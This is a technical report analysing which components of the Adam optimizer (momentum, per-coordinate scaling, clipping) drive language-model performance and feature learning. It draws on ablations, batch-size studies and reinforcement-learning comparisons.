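# Which Parts of the Adam Optimizer Drive the Learning of Particular Features

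## What are the parts of Adam, and how can one of them drive a feature?

A neural network learns through many small changes to its parameters (or weights), the numbers that fix what it outputs. At each step of training, a language model receives a batch of text and a loss function scores its predictions: the loss is high when the model gave low probability to the words that came next. Calculus then yields the gradient, a vector with one entry for each parameter. That entry, the parameter's gradient coordinate, is the rate at which the loss would rise if this parameter alone went up. An optimizer is the rule that turns the gradient into a change of the weights. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) has the simplest rule, which moves every parameter against its gradient coordinate and in proportion to it:

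$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \eta\, g_t$$

Here $w_t$ is the vector of weights at step $t$, $g_t$ is the gradient, and the learning rate $\eta$ scales the step. The method is stochastic because each gradient comes from a random batch, so it is a noisy estimate of the gradient on all the data.

Most language models are trained with a more elaborate rule called Adam, short for "adaptive moment estimation", which Kingma and Ba (2014) introduced in *Adam*. Newer optimizers have not replaced it. Orvieto (2026), in *Training LLMs*, a set of lecture slides, calls it a crucial component of even the most innovative training pipelines, and recent large-scale versions of its rival Muon still use Adam for some of the parameters. Most researchers who study Adam ask why it lowers the loss faster than SGD does. A narrower question, which requires examining Adam's operations separately, is which of them is responsible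 when training strengthens a particular feature of a model, such as its grasp of a rare word or a preference that nobody intended.

### The update rule and its special cases

Adam keeps two running averages for every parameter, one of the gradient and one of the squared gradient. At each step it moves both averages a fraction of the way toward the newest value, then updates the weights:

$$m_t = m_{t-1} + (1-\beta_1)\,(g_t - m_{t-1})$$

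$$v_t = v_{t-1} + (1-\beta_2)\,(g_t^2 - v_{t-1})$$

$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \eta\, \frac{\hat m_t}{\sqrt{\hat v_t} + \epsilon}$$

Adam applies every operation to each coordinate separately. The average $m$ is the momentum, and the division by $\sqrt{v}$ is the per-coordinate scaling. Both averages start at zero and are too small at first, so Adam divides them by $1-\beta_1^t$ and $1-\beta_2^t$. The hats mark the corrected values. Kingma and Ba recommended $\beta_1 = 0.9$, $\beta_2 = 0.999$, $\epsilon = 10^{-8}$ and a learning rate of 0.001. With these settings, $m$ covers roughly the last ten gradients and $v$ roughly the last thousand. The constant $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero, but where $\sqrt{v}$ is far smaller than $\epsilon$, it also makes the step proportional to the momentum, as it would be without the scaling. AdamW, the version in common use, adds weight decay, which pulls every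 weight toward zero by subtracting $\eta\lambda w_t$ at each step.

Multiplying the loss by 1,000 makes both $m$ and $\sqrt{v}$ 1,000 times larger, so their ratio doesn't change. The size of Adam's step therefore hardly depends on the size of the gradient, and for most parameters the learning rate $\eta$ is an approximate upper limit on the step. But Kingma and Ba note that a parameter whose gradient was zero at every earlier step can move by up to $\eta(1-\beta_1)/\sqrt{1-\beta_2}$, which is about $3.2\eta$ with their default settings.

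The ratio depends on how consistent the gradient is. Suppose one parameter has a gradient coordinate of 0.01 at every step, while another's is +100 or −100 at random. SGD moves the noisy parameter 10,000 times as far per step as the steady one. Under Adam, the steady parameter has $m = \sqrt{v} = 0.01$, so it moves by $\eta$ in the same direction at every step. The noisy one has $\sqrt{v} = 100$, but its momentum fluctuates around zero with a typical size of about 23, so it takes steps of about $0.23\,\eta$ that keep changing direction.

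Researchers get simpler optimizers out of Adam by switching parts off, and these are the raw material of the ablations. Orvieto and Gower (2025), in *In Search of Adam's Secret Sauce*, set out the main cases:

- With $\beta_1 = 0$ there is no momentum and the rule is RMSProp, an older method that divides the latest gradient by $\sqrt{v}$.
- With $\beta_1 = \beta_2 = \epsilon = 0$ each coordinate becomes $g/\sqrt{g^2}$, which is just the sign of $g$. This is SignSGD, or sign descent: every parameter moves by exactly $\eta$, up or down. (Adam's own first step is a sign step, since the bias correction makes $\hat m_1 = g_1$ and $\hat v_1 = g_1^2$.)
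- Signum takes the sign of the momentum, $w_{t+1} = w_t - \eta\,\mathrm{sign}(m_t)$. No setting of the two betas produces it. One has to replace $\sqrt{v}$ in the denominator by $\lvert m\rvert$.

Removing Adam's denominator leaves SGD with momentum. Bernstein, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *signSGD*, proposed Signum, a momentum version of sign descent that averages recent gradients and then takes the sign of the average. Taking the signs first can give a different result. If the recent gradients of a parameter are 10, −1, −1 and −1, their average is positive, but the average of their signs is negative. Unlike Adam, Signum takes a full step however noisy the momentum is. Orvieto and Gower rewrite Adam as a Signum step that shrinks as the noise grows.

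Clipping, a cap on large gradients, is a cheaper way to limit their influence. Zhang, Karimireddy and colleagues (2019), in *Why are Adaptive Methods Good for Attention Models?*, distinguish two forms of it. Global clipping shrinks the whole vector when its length exceeds a threshold $\tau$, and coordinate-wise clipping caps each entry at a threshold of its own:

$$\text{global: } \min\left\{1, \frac{\tau}{\lVert g\rVert}\right\} g \qquad\qquad \text{coordinate-wise: } \min\left\{1, \frac{\tau_i}{\lvert g_i\rvert}\right\} g_i$$

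Global clipping shortens the step without changing its direction, so a coordinate that was a hundred times larger than another remains so. Coordinate-wise clipping changes the direction, and when a single threshold $\tau$ is smaller than the magnitude of every entry, it is equivalent to sign descent with a step of $\eta\tau$. If coordinate-wise clipping helps in an experiment and global clipping does not, that is evidence that the imbalance between coordinates caused the problem, rather than the length of the step.

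### What a feature is, and how a step changes it

The literature uses "feature" loosely. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) applies it to any concept or relation in an input that researchers try to measure or manipulate inside a model. This report also uses it for dispositions of the model, such as a fondness for cats. *Putting a Face to Forgetting* (2026) describes the usual working picture, in which each feature $i$ has a fixed direction $\phi_i$ and, for a given input $x$, a strength $f_i(x)$. A layer's activations, the numbers it computes for $x$, form the vector $\sum_i f_i(x)\,\phi_i$. In this picture, training can strengthen a feature by pushing activations along its direction.

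This picture is only roughly right. Some features have no single direction. For example, transformers represent the days of the week around a circle. Results also depend on how the experimenter defines a feature. Lee and colleagues describe a small model trained on games of Othello. Linear probes, simple classifiers that look for a direction, distinguished black stones from white in its activations with only 62–75% accuracy, but "my stone" from "your stone" with 99%. So if a probe finds less of some feature after a change of optimizer, the model may have lost the feature or may encode it in a way the probe misses.

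Whatever the feature, suppose that a score $B(w)$ measures it. $B$ might be the log-probability of "cat" as the answer to a question about favorite animals, or the average projection of the activations onto $\phi_i$. For a small step $\Delta w$,

$$\Delta B \approx \nabla B \cdot \Delta w = \sum_i \frac{\partial B}{\partial w_i}\, \Delta w_i$$

This first-order rule underlies TracIn, a method by which Garima, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, estimate how much each training example changed a given prediction. Their score is the loss on a test example. With SGD the step is $-\eta g$ and the rule becomes $\Delta B \approx -\eta\,\nabla B \cdot g$, so when $B$ is a test loss, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes, a positive inner product of the two gradients means that the training step will lower it. For a trait score,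 which goes up as the trait gets stronger, the same positive product means that the step weakens the trait. With Adam the formula is different, as Garima and colleagues point out, because the step is different:

$$\Delta B \approx -\eta \sum_i \frac{\partial B}{\partial w_i}\,\frac{\hat m_i}{\sqrt{\hat v_i}+\epsilon}$$

On a classifier of handwritten digits with 240,000 parameters, the approximation's predicted change in loss at each step correlated with the actual change at 0.978 over 100 test images. This is good evidence for the approximation on single small steps in a small network. But the total over a whole run is a sum of thousands of such products, and $\nabla B$ changes between them as the weights move.

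The rule shows how a part of the optimizer can matter to a feature at all. The data and the current weights fix both $g$ and $\nabla B$; the optimizer determines how much weight each coordinate gets in the sum. Take a model with two parameters, a gradient of $(100, 1)$ and a behavior whose score has the gradient $(0.1, -1)$. With thresholds of 1 for clipping, one step has these effects:

| Optimizer | Step | Change in $B$ |
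|---|---|---|
| SGD | $-\eta\,(100,\ 1)$ | $-9\,\eta$ |
| SGD with global clipping | $-\eta\,(1.00,\ 0.01)$ | $-0.09\,\eta$ |
| SGD with coordinate-wise clipping | $-\eta\,(1,\ 1)$ | $+0.9\,\eta$ |
| SignSGD | $-\eta\,(1,\ 1)$ | $+0.9\,\eta$ |

If the gradient stayed at these values, RMSProp, Signum and Adam would all take the same step as SignSGD. Every optimizer in the table lowers the training loss, but SGD weakens the behavior while SignSGD strengthens it. Changing the learning rate $\eta$ would not reverse either effect, because for a single step it changes only the effect's size, not its sign.

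The example also depends on what counts as a coordinate, and fine-tuning often changes that. In LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, introduced, the original weight matrix $W_0$ stays frozen and training adjusts only an added product of two thin matrices:

$$W = W_0 + \frac{\alpha}{r}\, B A$$

If $W_0$ has $d$ rows and $k$ columns, then $B$ (here a matrix, no longer the score) is $d \times r$ and $A$ is $r \times k$. The rank $r$ is small, often about 8, and the constant $\alpha$ scales the addition. For a square matrix of width 4,096, rank 8 means 65,536 trainable numbers instead of almost 17 million. $A$ starts out random and $B$ starts at zero, so the model is unchanged at first. Because $B$ is zero, the gradient for $A$ is also zero at the first step, and only $B$ moves. Adam's per-coordinate scaling now applies to the entries of $A$ and $B$, whose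 gradients can differ greatly in size, rather than to those of $W$, so a finding about Adam under LoRA may not carry over to full fine-tuning, or vice versa.

### Three things "drives" can mean

A claim that per-coordinate scaling "drives" a feature may mean that the model would learn the feature without it, but later. To test this, one counts the steps until $B$ reaches some level, with and without the scaling. Kingma and Ba ran an early, related test on film reviews, using the presence of each of 10,000 words as inputs, most of which are zero for any given review. Adam and AdaGrad, an older optimizer with per-coordinate scaling, both converged faster than SGD with momentum, but the experiment tracked the loss rather than the learning of any particular word.

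The claim may instead be that the part makes the network learn one feature rather than another. In this case the data allow more than one solution and the optimizer influences which one the network reaches, so longer training may not close the gap. Pascanu, Lyle and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizers Qualitatively Alter Solutions And We Should Leverage This*, argue that this happens in general, because a neural network's loss has many minima and different paths lead to different ones. In one of their demonstrations, small networks learned three scrambled versions of a digit-recognition task in sequence. Networks trained with Shampoo, which scales the gradient by matrices instead of coordinate by coordinate, learned representations that filled fewer dimensions than those from SGD or AdamW, even from the same starting weights, and forgot less of the earlier tasks. The paper presents its examples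 as close to thought experiments. This one shows that the optimizer can change the end state, but not that it can make a network learn a particular feature over a particular alternative.

The strongest reading is that the part is necessary, meaning that no setting of everything else produces the feature without it. The abstract of *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) calls adaptive optimizers necessary for subliminal learning in language models, in which a student model picks up a teacher's trait from data that never mention it. Elsewhere, the paper uses the weaker word "facilitate". A single success without the part would refute necessity but not facilitation. *Subliminal Steering* (2026) reports such a success in a related setup, where plain SGD transferred a hidden trait after enough hyperparameter search.

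### Why the loss is not enough, and why every variant needs its own tuning

Most ablations of Adam report only the loss, which is a poor guide to features, partly because it is an average over all tokens (the words and word pieces that a model predicts). Suppose a feature matters for one token in 10,000, and learning it improves the log-probability of that token by 5. The average loss then falls by 0.0005. When Orvieto and Gower trained the same model with Adam from three random starting points, their two-sigma interval corresponded to about 0.01 in the loss. That is about twenty times the change from the feature, so you could not tell from the loss curve whether a model had learned it.

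Two runs can reach similar loss and still learn different features. Blank and colleagues found that student models trained with plain SGD reached a loss about as low as those trained with Adam, but did not pick up the trait. If a variant lacks the feature and also has a much worse loss, it may have learned less of everything, so comparing runs at similar loss is more informative.

That comparison is fair only if each variant uses a learning rate that suits it. SGD multiplies $\eta$ by the gradient, while Adam multiplies it by a ratio that rarely exceeds 1, so the same learning rate produces different step sizes. In Orvieto and Gower's experiments, Adam did best at 0.008. For SGD with global clipping, they searched from about 0.03 to 2.0, all above Adam's best value. An experimenter who removed Adam's denominator but kept its learning rate would mostly be measuring the effect of a badly sized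 step.

Even the standard baseline can be poorly tuned. In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025) got up to a twofold speedup from a widely copied AdamW recipe for a 100-million-parameter model by tuning only the learning rate. That is as much as had been claimed for many new optimizers. Other settings also transfer poorly between optimizers. The best weight decay was about 0.1 for AdamW and about 0.6 for Lion, an optimizer based on signs. They also saw rankings flip late in training as the learning rate decayed, which is a reason to compare finished runs.

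Matching the typical size of the early steps across optimizers is a partial remedy. *Survey of Optimizers* (2026) treats this as a useful calibration but no substitute for tuning, and recommends giving each method a comparable search budget. Experimenters normally pick the learning rate that gives the lowest loss, but a feature may appear more readily at a different rate. A claim that a feature fails to appear without some part of Adam is therefore much more convincing when the experimenters measured the feature across the whole range of learning rates.

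## How much of Adam's performance does each part account for?

Orvieto and Gower tested Adam's components more thoroughly than most, training over 1,500 language models and tuning every variant on its own grid of settings. Their main comparison trained a transformer with 160 million parameters on 3.2 billion tokens of SlimPajama, a cleaned text collection. That is 20 tokens per parameter, roughly the ratio that makes the best use of a fixed amount of computation. Each batch held 256 sequences of 2,048 tokens, or about half a million tokens, so a run lasted only about 6,200 steps.

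Each model's score is its perplexity on 100 million tokens kept out of training. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss. A model with a perplexity of 22 is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among 22 equally likely tokens, so lower is better.

| Optimizer | Momentum | Size of each coordinate's step | Validation perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adam | yes | divided by $\sqrt{v}$ | 21.86 ± 0.21 |
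| Signum | before the sign | fixed | 23.23 ± 0.16 |
| RMSProp | none | divided by $\sqrt{v}$ | 27.04 ± 0.34 |
| SGD with coordinate-wise clipping (and global clipping) | yes | proportional, with a cap | 33.40 ± 0.39 |
| SignSGD | after the sign | average of signs | 36.78 ± 0.57 |
| SGD with global clipping | yes | proportional | 37.76 ± 0.61 |
| SGD | yes | proportional | 53.62 ± 5.14 |

The intervals are two-sigma ranges over three random starting points. Every SGD row includes momentum. The SignSGD row appears to include it too, applied after taking the sign of the gradient, since the paper lists tuning runs only for that version of SignSGD.

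### What each swap costs

Signum keeps Adam's momentum but gives every coordinate a step of the same size, and its perplexity is 1.37 points higher than Adam's. Orvieto and Gower report that Signum closes 96% of the gap between SGD and Adam. That figure is correct, but it makes Signum look better because the gap starts from SGD without any clipping, which hardly anyone uses to train a language model. If the gap is measured from SGD with global clipping, Signum closes 91% of it, or 89% if one compares losses instead of perplexities.

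The remaining 1.37 points of perplexity also take many steps to make up, because they amount to a difference of 0.06 in the loss, which falls very slowly late in a run. Adam reached Signum's final perplexity with three quarters of the training budget, so Signum needs about a third more training to catch up.

Removing momentum from Adam gives RMSProp and worsens the result by 5.2 points. The table has no row for sign descent without momentum, but the tuning grid for RMSProp gives a bound because it included $\beta_2 = 0$, which makes RMSProp pure sign descent. The best setting on the grid reached 27.04, so pure sign descent presumably did no better. If so, momentum improves Signum's result by at least 3.8 points.

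Momentum helps this much only if it is applied before taking the sign. Averaging the gradients first and then taking the sign gives 23.23, while the reverse order gives 36.78, almost ten points worse than RMSProp without momentum. The experiments don't establish why, but a likely reason is that taking the sign first discards the size of each gradient. Size matters when a parameter gets many small gradients in one direction and a few large ones in the other, which is common in text because most batches don't contain a given word. RMSProp avoids this problem because it divides by a running estimate of the typical gradient size, so an unusually large gradient still produces an unusually large step.

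Clipping accounts for a surprising amount. Global clipping alone improves SGD from 53.62 to 37.76. In these runs, gradients were clipped before they were averaged, which stopped a single enormous gradient from dominating the momentum for dozens of steps. Adding coordinate-wise clipping brought a further improvement of 4.4 points, but this was a weak test of coordinate-wise clipping because the cap was 1. A gradient of length 1 spread evenly over 160 million coordinates has entries of about 0.00008, so the cap can have changed only a few extreme entries and left the imbalance among the rest.

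Adam's smaller parts contribute almost nothing to the final result. Without bias correction, the perplexity was 21.89. Values of $\epsilon$ from $10^{-6}$ down to $10^{-15}$ all gave about the same perplexity, and only $\epsilon = 10^{-3}$, which is large enough to switch off the scaling for many parameters, made it worse (23.34). Removing global clipping made the results slightly worse and noisier.

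### Why the contributions do not add up

The 15.9-point gap between globally clipped SGD and Adam measures what per-coordinate scaling adds to an optimizer that already has momentum, and the 5.2-point gap between RMSProp and Adam measures what momentum adds to one that already has scaling. These gaps can't be used to divide Adam's performance between the two parts, because measuring what either part does alone would require a run with neither, which the table doesn't include.

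If the two parts affected perplexity independently, removing momentum from clipped SGD would raise perplexity by the same 5.2 points as removing it from Adam, and the missing run, clipped SGD without momentum, would score about 42.9. If they affected the loss independently, their effects on perplexity would multiply instead of adding, and the same run would score about 46.7. The score expected under "no interaction" therefore depends on the scale, and nobody can check either prediction without the run.

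The rows also differ in more than the named part. Adam, Signum and RMSProp had a weight decay of 0.1, while SGD had none, because weight decay hurt its performance at the high learning rates it needs. Each number is therefore best read as the drop in performance from one particular swap with everything else retuned.

### Is Signum as good as Adam?

Zhao, Morwani and colleagues (2024) got better results with Signum in *Deconstructing What Makes a Good Optimizer for Autoregressive Language Models*. They trained models of four sizes, from 150 million to 1.2 billion parameters, using Adam, Signum, SGD and two relatives of Adam, Lion and Adafactor. Only SGD did worse than the rest. Signum reached about the same loss as Adam at every size and was about as tolerant of a badly chosen learning rate. When they set Adam's two betas equal, it behaved almost exactly like Signum.

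Sequence length explains part of the disagreement. Zhao and colleagues trained on sequences of 512 tokens, a quarter of the length used in the table above. When Orvieto and Gower repeated their own comparison at 512, Adam's lead over Signum shrank from 1.37 points to about 0.7. This change doesn't isolate the effect of length, because they kept 256 sequences in each batch and the same total number of tokens, so each batch had a quarter as many tokens and each run took four times as many steps.

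Tuning probably explains another part. Zhao and colleagues tried learning rates in steps of about 3.2, where Orvieto and Gower used steps of 2. They also tuned one setting at a time, starting from $\beta_1 = 0.9$ and $\beta_2 = 0.95$, and acknowledge that this can miss interactions. In Orvieto and Gower's larger sweep, the best $\beta_2$ rose with $\beta_1$, so changing either alone looks unhelpful even when changing both would help. For a model with 410 million parameters, they found the popular pair (0.9, 0.95) clearly worse than the best pair. Signum has only one beta, so a coarse search should hurt it less. Weight decay is unlikely to explain the difference, since a substantial gap remained when Orvieto and Gower removed it and switched to another dataset, FineWeb.

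Whether two optimizers perform "about the same" also depends on how large a difference counts. At perplexities in the twenties, a gap of 0.7 points is roughly 0.03 in the loss. Zhao and colleagues treat improvements of up to 0.02 as minor, and a difference of 0.03 is easy to overlook on plots that also have to fit SGD. The two studies' results agree more than their summaries suggest. Signum recovers most of Adam's advantage over SGD, but careful tuning reveals a remaining gap between Signum and Adam, more so in the runs with long sequences. It is unknown whether that gap grows or shrinks with scale, because the fine-grained comparison stopped at 160 million parameters.

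A broader benchmark makes the ranking look even less stable. In *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining*, Semenov, Pagliardini and Jaggi (2025) compared eleven optimizers, not including SGD, over 2,900 training runs. Signum did poorly with small batches of about 16,000 tokens. With batches eight times as large, Signum and nearly every other method beat AdamW when training a model with 124 million parameters on one or two billion tokens. AdamW did better relative to the other methods in longer runs, where its best $\beta_2$ was 0.999, far from the nearly equal betas that Orvieto and Gower recommend.

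AdEMAMix was the most consistent winner in that benchmark. It keeps Adam's per-coordinate scaling and adds a second, much slower momentum average, so better averaging could still improve performance without any change to the scaling. But the order of close competitors is weak evidence of which is better, because the speedup Wen and colleagues got just by retuning AdamW's learning rate is larger than the whole difference between Signum and Adam.

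### The gap to SGD depends on the batch size

The half-million-token batches account for much of SGD's poor performance in the first table. Srećković, Geiping and Orvieto (2025), in *Is your batch size the problem?*, trained a similar 160-million-parameter model on 1.3 billion tokens with three batch sizes. They used sequences of 512 tokens, tuned the learning rate and momentum of both optimizers, and ran SGD with momentum and global clipping.

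| Sequences per batch | Steps (approx.) | Adam | SGD | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 40,000 | 28.77 | 30.76 | 1.99 |
| 256 | 10,000 | 28.20 | 33.08 | 4.88 |
| 1,024 | 2,500 | 29.36 | 65.94 | 36.58 |

Adam's perplexity barely changes when the batch size increases sixteenfold, while SGD's more than doubles. The last row has as many tokens per batch as the comparison by Orvieto and Gower. If they had used smaller batches, per-coordinate scaling would have looked far less important. Momentum also mattered much more at large batch sizes for both optimizers. SGD diverged without clipping at large batch sizes, although it did equally well without it at small ones.

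Since all these runs saw the same number of tokens, larger batches also meant fewer steps. To separate the effects of batch size and step count, Srećković and colleagues trained more models with between 2,500 and 160,000 steps and batches of 8 to 1,024 sequences. At a fixed number of steps, the gap between Adam and SGD still grew with the batch size. More steps narrowed it, and with enough steps SGD caught up with Adam or passed it. So SGD still works with large batches, but it makes hardly any more progress per step as the batch grows, while Adam makes more, up to a point.

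With very small batches, SGD finished ahead of Adam on models with 410 million and 1 billion parameters. These runs used 8 and 16 sequences per batch and took 500,000 and 850,000 steps. Training a large model this way is impractical on a cluster, where efficiency requires batches of up to millions of tokens. But the result means that explanations of Adam can't treat any handicap SGD has as a fixed property of text and transformers.

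In *Small Batch Size Training for Language Models*, Marek, Lotfi and colleagues (2025) compared SGD without momentum, Adam, Adafactor and Muon on a model with 30 million parameters. They searched densely over each optimizer's settings at batch sizes from 1 to 4,096 sequences. With one sequence per batch, all four reached a similar loss, and the differences widened as the batch grew.

On larger models, SGD still comes close to AdamW, but the results are slightly less favorable to it. On a model with 1.3 billion parameters, plain SGD with one sequence per batch matched AdamW with 512 sequences per batch. But AdamW used standard settings not tuned for this model, while SGD used the best of four learning rates. On a model with 124 million parameters, where Marek and colleagues tuned the learning rate of every method, SGD performed slightly worse than AdamW.

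Their study also casts some doubt on the runs in which SGD won. With $\beta_2 = 0.95$, a gradient loses half its weight in Adam's denominator after 13 or 14 steps. If each batch has 512 sequences, the estimate draws on thousands of sequences, but with one sequence per batch it rests on a couple of dozen. Marek and colleagues therefore propose to keep this half-life constant in tokens. When the batch size changes from $B$ to $B^*$, the new setting is

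$$\beta_2^* = \beta_2^{\,B^*/B}$$

Reducing the batch size from 512 sequences to one raises β2 from 0.95 to 0.9999. With this correction, Adam performed as well with small batches as with larger ones, although small batches had appeared to hurt it in an earlier study by another researcher.

Srećković and colleagues held $\beta_2$ at 0.95 throughout. If that value suits batches of half a million tokens, as it did for Orvieto and Gower, the rule would give about 0.998 for the run with 410 million parameters. SGD may therefore have beaten a version of Adam whose denominator was noisier than necessary. The main pattern would still hold, because both studies found that the gap widens at large batch sizes, where 0.95 is a reasonable choice.

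### Why a larger batch helps Adam more

A larger batch gives a more accurate gradient. What the optimizer gains from that depends on how it turns the gradient into a step. Take one parameter whose true gradient is $\mu$, and suppose that a single example gives $\mu$ plus Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$. Averaging over $B$ examples reduces the noise to $\sigma/\sqrt{B}$. The expected step of SGD is $-\eta\mu$ whatever the batch size. The expected step of sign descent is

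$$-\eta\,\,\mathrm{erf}\!\left(\sqrt{\frac{B}{2}}\;\frac{\mu}{\sigma}\right)$$

where erf is the error function, which is nearly linear around zero and levels off at 1. The formula follows from the probability of getting the sign right. If the noise swamps the signal, the sign is barely better than a coin toss, and steps up and down nearly cancel. Let $\mu$ be 1% of $\sigma$. With one example the expected step is $0.008\,\eta$, with 100 examples it is $0.08\,\eta$, and with 10,000 it is $0.68\,\eta$. A hundredfold increase in the batch first brings a tenfold increase in progress, and then the gain tapers off as the sign becomes reliable.

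If the number of training tokens is fixed, a batch sixteen times larger leaves a sixteenth of the steps. To cover the same distance, SGD must raise its learning rate sixteenfold, but it may overshoot along the directions of sharpest curvature long before reaching that rate. Sign descent has to raise its learning rate only fourfold, because the larger batch makes the gradient signs more reliable and this provides the other factor of four. Srećković and colleagues use this argument, which builds on earlier theory, to explain their results, assuming that Adam behaves enough like sign descent. The formula leaves out that Adam also shortens its steps where noise dominates.

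Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When and How SignSGD Outperforms SGD*, work out how far the advantage extends in a solvable model. The model is a linear regression with infinitely many features, in which the variance of the $j$-th feature falls off as $j^{-q}$. A second exponent, $s$, is larger when the target depends mostly on the high-variance features, which makes the task easier. They ask for the critical batch size, the largest batch that keeps the final error within a fixed factor of what single-example batches achieve. For a budget of $D$ examples and over a wide range of tasks, it grows as

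$$B_{\text{SGD}} \sim D^{\,1-1/\alpha} \qquad\qquad B_{\text{sign}} \sim D^{\,1-1/(2\alpha)} \qquad\qquad \alpha = s + \tfrac{1}{q}$$

and where an exponent would be negative, the critical batch size simply stays constant. With $s = 1$ and $q = 4$ the exponents are 0.2 and 0.6. For a million examples, leaving constant factors aside, that is a batch of about 16 for SGD and about 4,000 for sign descent. In simulations of this task, sign descent tolerated the largest batches, Adam came second and SGD last. On harder tasks the theory gives sign descent a second advantage, a lower error from the same data even with single-example batches.

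The theory assumes that each feature lines up with a single parameter and that gradient noise is larger in directions where the loss curves more. When Wang and colleagues rotated the features away from the parameters, or made the noise equal in all directions, the advantage of sign descent shrank. Useful features in a real network need not coincide with single weights, so how well the first assumption holds has to be tested.

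In a modest test on a language model with about 100 million parameters, they fitted a seven-parameter curve to the training losses at batch sizes 64 and 128. The curve predicted the loss at 256 well for both sign descent and Adam, which supports the predicted dependence on batch size over one doubling.

Srećković and colleagues also tested whether SGD's problem at large batch sizes comes from the length of its steps or their direction. They used grafting, which takes the direction from one optimizer and the length from another. With 1,024 sequences per batch, steps with Adam's direction and SGD's length did about as well as Adam, while steps with SGD's direction and Adam's length did about as badly as SGD. Capping the largest 10% of the momentum's coordinates at every step, a much tighter cap than the one in the first table, narrowed the gap with Adam but didn't close it. So the problem comes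 from the relative sizes of the coordinates, and a better overall step length can't fix it.

### Reinforcement learning is different

All the comparisons so far concern pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text. Developers then often apply reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, a program checks them, and training makes the successful ones more likely. *Do We Need Adam?* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) tested the usual optimizers in this setting, mostly with GRPO, an algorithm that scores each answer relative to other answers to the same problem. The tests covered all four combinations of momentum and per-coordinate scaling, which the pretraining table does not. The figures are average scores on six benchmarks, five of mathematics and one of graduate-level science, with answers limited to about 3,000 or 8,000 tokens.

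| Model and answer limit | AdamW (both) | RMSProp (scaling only) | SGD with momentum | SGD (neither) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, 3,000 | 55.6 | 57.5 | 47.1 | 55.8 |
| Qwen3-8B, 8,000 | 69.5 | 71.1 | 67.3 | 70.0 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, 3,000 | 46.0 | 46.8 | 48.9 | 48.6 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, 8,000 | 58.2 | 59.0 | 57.7 | 56.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, 3,000 | 29.2 | 29.5 | 27.4 | 29.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, 8,000 | 27.6 | 28.4 | 27.9 | 29.6 |

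Neither momentum nor per-coordinate scaling helps consistently. RMSProp, which has per-coordinate scaling but no momentum, scores at least slightly higher than AdamW in every row, so removing momentum from AdamW never hurt. RMSProp beats plain SGD in four rows and loses in two. Most of these differences are small enough that they could be due to chance. Two of the six benchmarks are AIME exams with 30 problems each, and one problem on either exam changes the average by more than half a point. The one large difference, the 47.1 for SGD with momentum, comes almost entirely from those two exams. The results are much stronger evidence that SGD matches AdamW here than that it beats AdamW.

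SGD also kept up with AdamW in other tests. It was 8.7 percentage points ahead on programming problems with the smaller Qwen model, and 0.6 to 1.5 points behind in a longer run of 500 steps on tasks that became harder as the model improved. It also did about as well as AdamW under PPO, an older reinforcement learning algorithm. As in pretraining, SGD needed a much higher learning rate than AdamW.

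Mukherjee and colleagues offer two measurements as explanations, one of which concerns momentum. In supervised fine-tuning, where the model imitates given answers, the cosine similarity between the momentum and the next gradient was 0.997. In reinforcement learning it was −0.007, so past gradients were almost no help in predicting the next one. Mukherjee and colleagues attribute this to the changing data, since the model generates its own training examples, but ordinary gradient noise would also produce a similarity near zero.

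The other measurement concerns scaling and is less convincing. The standard deviation of $\sqrt{v}$ across parameters was about 22 times larger in supervised fine-tuning than in reinforcement learning. This was taken as evidence that parameters in reinforcement learning need less individual treatment. However, the values of $\sqrt{v}$ were also much smaller overall in reinforcement learning. Dividing every gradient by 22 would shrink the standard deviation by the same factor without changing Adam's steps. The need for per-coordinate scaling depends on how much $\sqrt{v}$ varies relative to its typical size, which the standard deviation alone doesn't measure.

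The scores are similar, but the optimizers change very different numbers of parameters. In the larger Qwen model, AdamW moved about 9% of the parameters by more than a small threshold, RMSProp about 14%, and SGD about 0.01%, with or without momentum. The likely cause is that these models store their weights in a 16-bit format, which rounds away changes that are tiny compared with the weight. Per-coordinate scaling enlarges the steps of parameters with small gradients, so many of them survive rounding, while SGD leaves them too small. Two optimizers can therefore train models that solve mathematics problems equally well even though one changes hundreds of times as many weights, and a mathematics benchmark doesn't measure what else those extra changes affected.

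## What does per-coordinate scaling add to signed momentum, and which parameters need it?

Signum moves every parameter by the same amount, and in pretraining it performs slightly worse than Adam by the end. Any benefit from Adam's denominator must come from which steps it shrinks and by how much. If Adam's two averaging constants are equal, a few lines of algebra show exactly how much the denominator shrinks each step.

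### Adam as a damped sign step

Let $\beta_1 = \beta_2 = \beta$, ignore $\epsilon$, and write $m$ and $v$ for the bias-corrected averages. For any one parameter, $m$ is then a weighted mean of its past gradients, and $v$ is the mean of their squares with the same weights. The mean of the squares always equals the square of the mean plus the variance, so

$$v = m^2 + s^2$$

where $s^2$ is the weighted variance of the parameter's recent gradients. Putting this into Adam's step and dividing top and bottom by $\lvert m\rvert$ gives

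$$\frac{m}{\sqrt{v}} = \frac{m}{\sqrt{m^2 + s^2}} = \frac{\mathrm{sign}(m)}{\sqrt{1 + s^2/m^2}}$$

The numerator is Signum's step, and the denominator is at least 1, so dividing by it never enlarges that step. A parameter whose gradient never changes has $s = 0$ and takes the full step $\eta$. The step falls to $1/\sqrt{10}$, or 0.32, of full size when $s$ is three times $\lvert m\rvert$, and to 0.10 when $s$ is ten times $\lvert m\rvert$.

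The idea comes from Balles and Hennig (2018), in *Dissecting Adam*, who split Adam into a direction, given by the sign, and a magnitude, given by an estimate of the gradient's relative variance. They also studied each aspect without the other, and blamed the sign for the cases in which Adam generalizes worse than SGD. In their account the variance estimate was approximate. Orvieto and Gower showed that equal constants make it exact, and that once the bias correction has faded, $s^2$ follows an update of its own:

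$$s_t^2 = \beta\, s_{t-1}^2 + \beta(1-\beta)\,(g_t - m_{t-1})^2$$

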